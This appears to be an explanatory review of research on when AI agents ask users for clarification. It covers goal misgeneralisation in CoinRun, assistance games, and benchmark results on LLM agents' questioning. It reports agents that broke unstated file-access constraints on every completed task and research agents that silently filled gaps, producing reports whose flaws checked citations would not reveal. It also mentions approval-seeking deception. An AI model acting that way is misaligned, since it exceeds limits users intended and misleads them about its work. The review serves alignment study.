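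The researchers conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, since the original CoinRun agents missed the coin a little less often than they would have if it were invisible. The features could contain a faint trace of the coin that the second policy didn't use. Still, the experiment points to the most serious limit on asking, which is that adjusting an agent's threshold for uncertainty won't make it ask at the right moment if training never made it separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level.

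When a mistake could be irreversible, asking only when a question seems worthwhile may not be safe enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that tries to maximise its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. It proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in a standard sense, the rate of questions and the agent's regret can both fall towards zero over time. This is a strong condition, because it limits what the mentor might want before the agent has asked anything.

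### Learning a goal by working with a person

In an assistance game, uncertainty about the goal is part of the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines it as a game between a human and a robot with one shared reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and robot's actions, and θ describes the human's goal. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human act. In the paper's example, they build one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the human knows which one.

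The agent can then learn from the user's choices without asking a question. Suppose users pick the kind of object they want 95% of the time, and the yellow-cube agent sees its user choose the red cube over the yellow ball. The odds of the yellow rule against the cube rule move from 9:1 to 9:19, so the cube rule now has a probability of 68%.

This inference depends on a correct model of the user. If the ball was out of reach, choosing the cube is weak evidence of what the user wants. A person who knows the robot is watching may also choose a more informative action than they otherwise would, and the robot should take that into account.

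The shared reward removes one reason to mislead people. The assistant's success depends on the person's true goal, not their approval, so it gains nothing by winning approval through deception. But for an assistant trained on imperfect data, this holds only to the extent that training scores it on goals people really have.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that the approach can work in a fairly complex setting. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in a Minecraft-like world, but does not know the design in advance. Evaluators rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation. Training it required a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant's actions.

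There are limits on how well a human and an assistant can learn to cooperate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. The paper's algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best joint plan in hindsight would have earned. The average shortfall from this level shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the fourth root of the number of rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. These are worst-case results, so a particular assistant may do much better, but they suggest that no general method will always find the best way to cooperate.

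### Whether language-model agents ask

An agent built on a language model can ask its user in words what the task means. How often it does so varies greatly with the model, the task and the surrounding software.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026, *LHAW*) removed important details from tasks that agents could otherwise do, and gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the share of attempts in which three of the models used the tool.

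| Model | Tool-use tasks | Office tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

On the tool-use tasks, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, although Claude asked about half as many questions. The models also responded to how disruptive a question would be. Claude asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the instructions described the user as sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, but 124 when they described a busy executive. Asking fewer questions reduced the gain in partial task scores from 25.6 points to 16.7.

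Agents asked for clarification much less often in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) than in *LHAW*. *AM-Bench* ran five newer models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for 20,160 attempts at 48 tasks. On the underspecified versions, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of attempts in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. The two studies used different tasks and models, and part of the gap may come from the explicit questioning tool in *LHAW*.

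Agents rarely asked about missing constraints, such as which files they were not allowed to open. When the instructions left these out, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but every completed attempt broke at least one of the intended constraints. This is a harsh standard, since nobody had told the agents the rules. Unlike a missing goal, which leaves an agent stuck, missing constraints don't prevent it from finishing the task.

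Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would help, without answering the agents' questions, by replacing each attempt that contained a question with the same system's results under full instructions. By this estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Real answers might help less, because the researchers assumed that one question would recover all the missing information.

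### Recognising an ambiguity without asking about it

Agents may fail to ask for clarification because they don't notice that anything is missing, or because they notice but proceed anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions when asked to answer them.

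The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. Some of their apparent recognition was therefore a tendency to say "ambiguous". Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less, although the passages couldn't show which Annie the user meant. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers people find helpful and gives models little reason to express doubt.

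The main problem with research agents, which search the web and write long reports, seems to be that they don't notice ambiguity. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed scope limits, technical terms or preferences from research questions and gave them to three such agents. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Their reports covered less of what the original question required, but the citations were as accurate as before, so a reader who checked the sources would not have found the mistake.

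The agents' searches also contained more words that came from neither the user's question nor any document they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents filled the gaps with what they had learned in training. A prior would have this effect, though word counts are only indirect evidence of it. Reports that stated an assumption usually lost more quality than reports that didn't. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the gap was large, so this doesn't mean that stating them did harm.

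### Too many questions and unclear answers

An agent that asks about everything would be of little use, because people leave many things vague on purpose. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that human partners in a building task rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly. In many cases, clarifying the instruction would not have helped them finish the task.

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't teach it when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper proposes training with two rewards. The first depends on whether the model asks when a query is ambiguous and answers when it isn't. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Without the first,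 training could produce a habit of asking even when the query is clear, like Gopher's "What's 6?".

Asking better questions can reduce the number that users have to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to favour questions that users can answer and whose answers affect the result of a programming task. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

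An answer can be ambiguous too. If the yellow-cube agent asks what the user wants and is told "the same sort of thing as last time", it loses 0.6 for asking and learns nothing. Asking "the ball or the red cube?" would resolve the ambiguity, but to ask that, the agent has to know which two objectives to distinguish. Agents also misread clear answers. In the study by Pu and colleagues, an AI judge flagged signs of this in 30% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included a question, and in 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The judge also flagged many questions that bundled several requests together.

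### Retraining when the tasks change

If an agent neither notices its mistake nor asks, someone else has to find the mistake. Leike's remedy, retraining with a trusted reward, relies on people noticing that the tasks have changed. In *What is inner alignment?*, he argues that this remedy reduces inner alignment to problems developers must solve anyway, such as reliably evaluating the agent's behaviour.

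The yellow-cube case shows why detection can't rely on the agent's observations alone. Every lifetime still starts with a rewarded yellow cube, as in training, so the designers would have to check what users wanted. A few checks could expose a complete reversal, because two cube users in a row are 81 times as likely under the reversed odds as under the training odds. Detecting a rise in the share of cube users from 10% to 15% would take hundreds of checks, though even that change is enough to make asking better than committing to the ball.

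Even if retraining comes in time and uses the right reward, it corrects only the agent's prior, and the agent still doesn't know what a particular user wants. After training on the reversed odds, the yellow-cube agent would go to the cube every time. It would be wrong for the one user in ten who wants yellow things, and with a penalty of 0.6 for asking, it still wouldn't ask.
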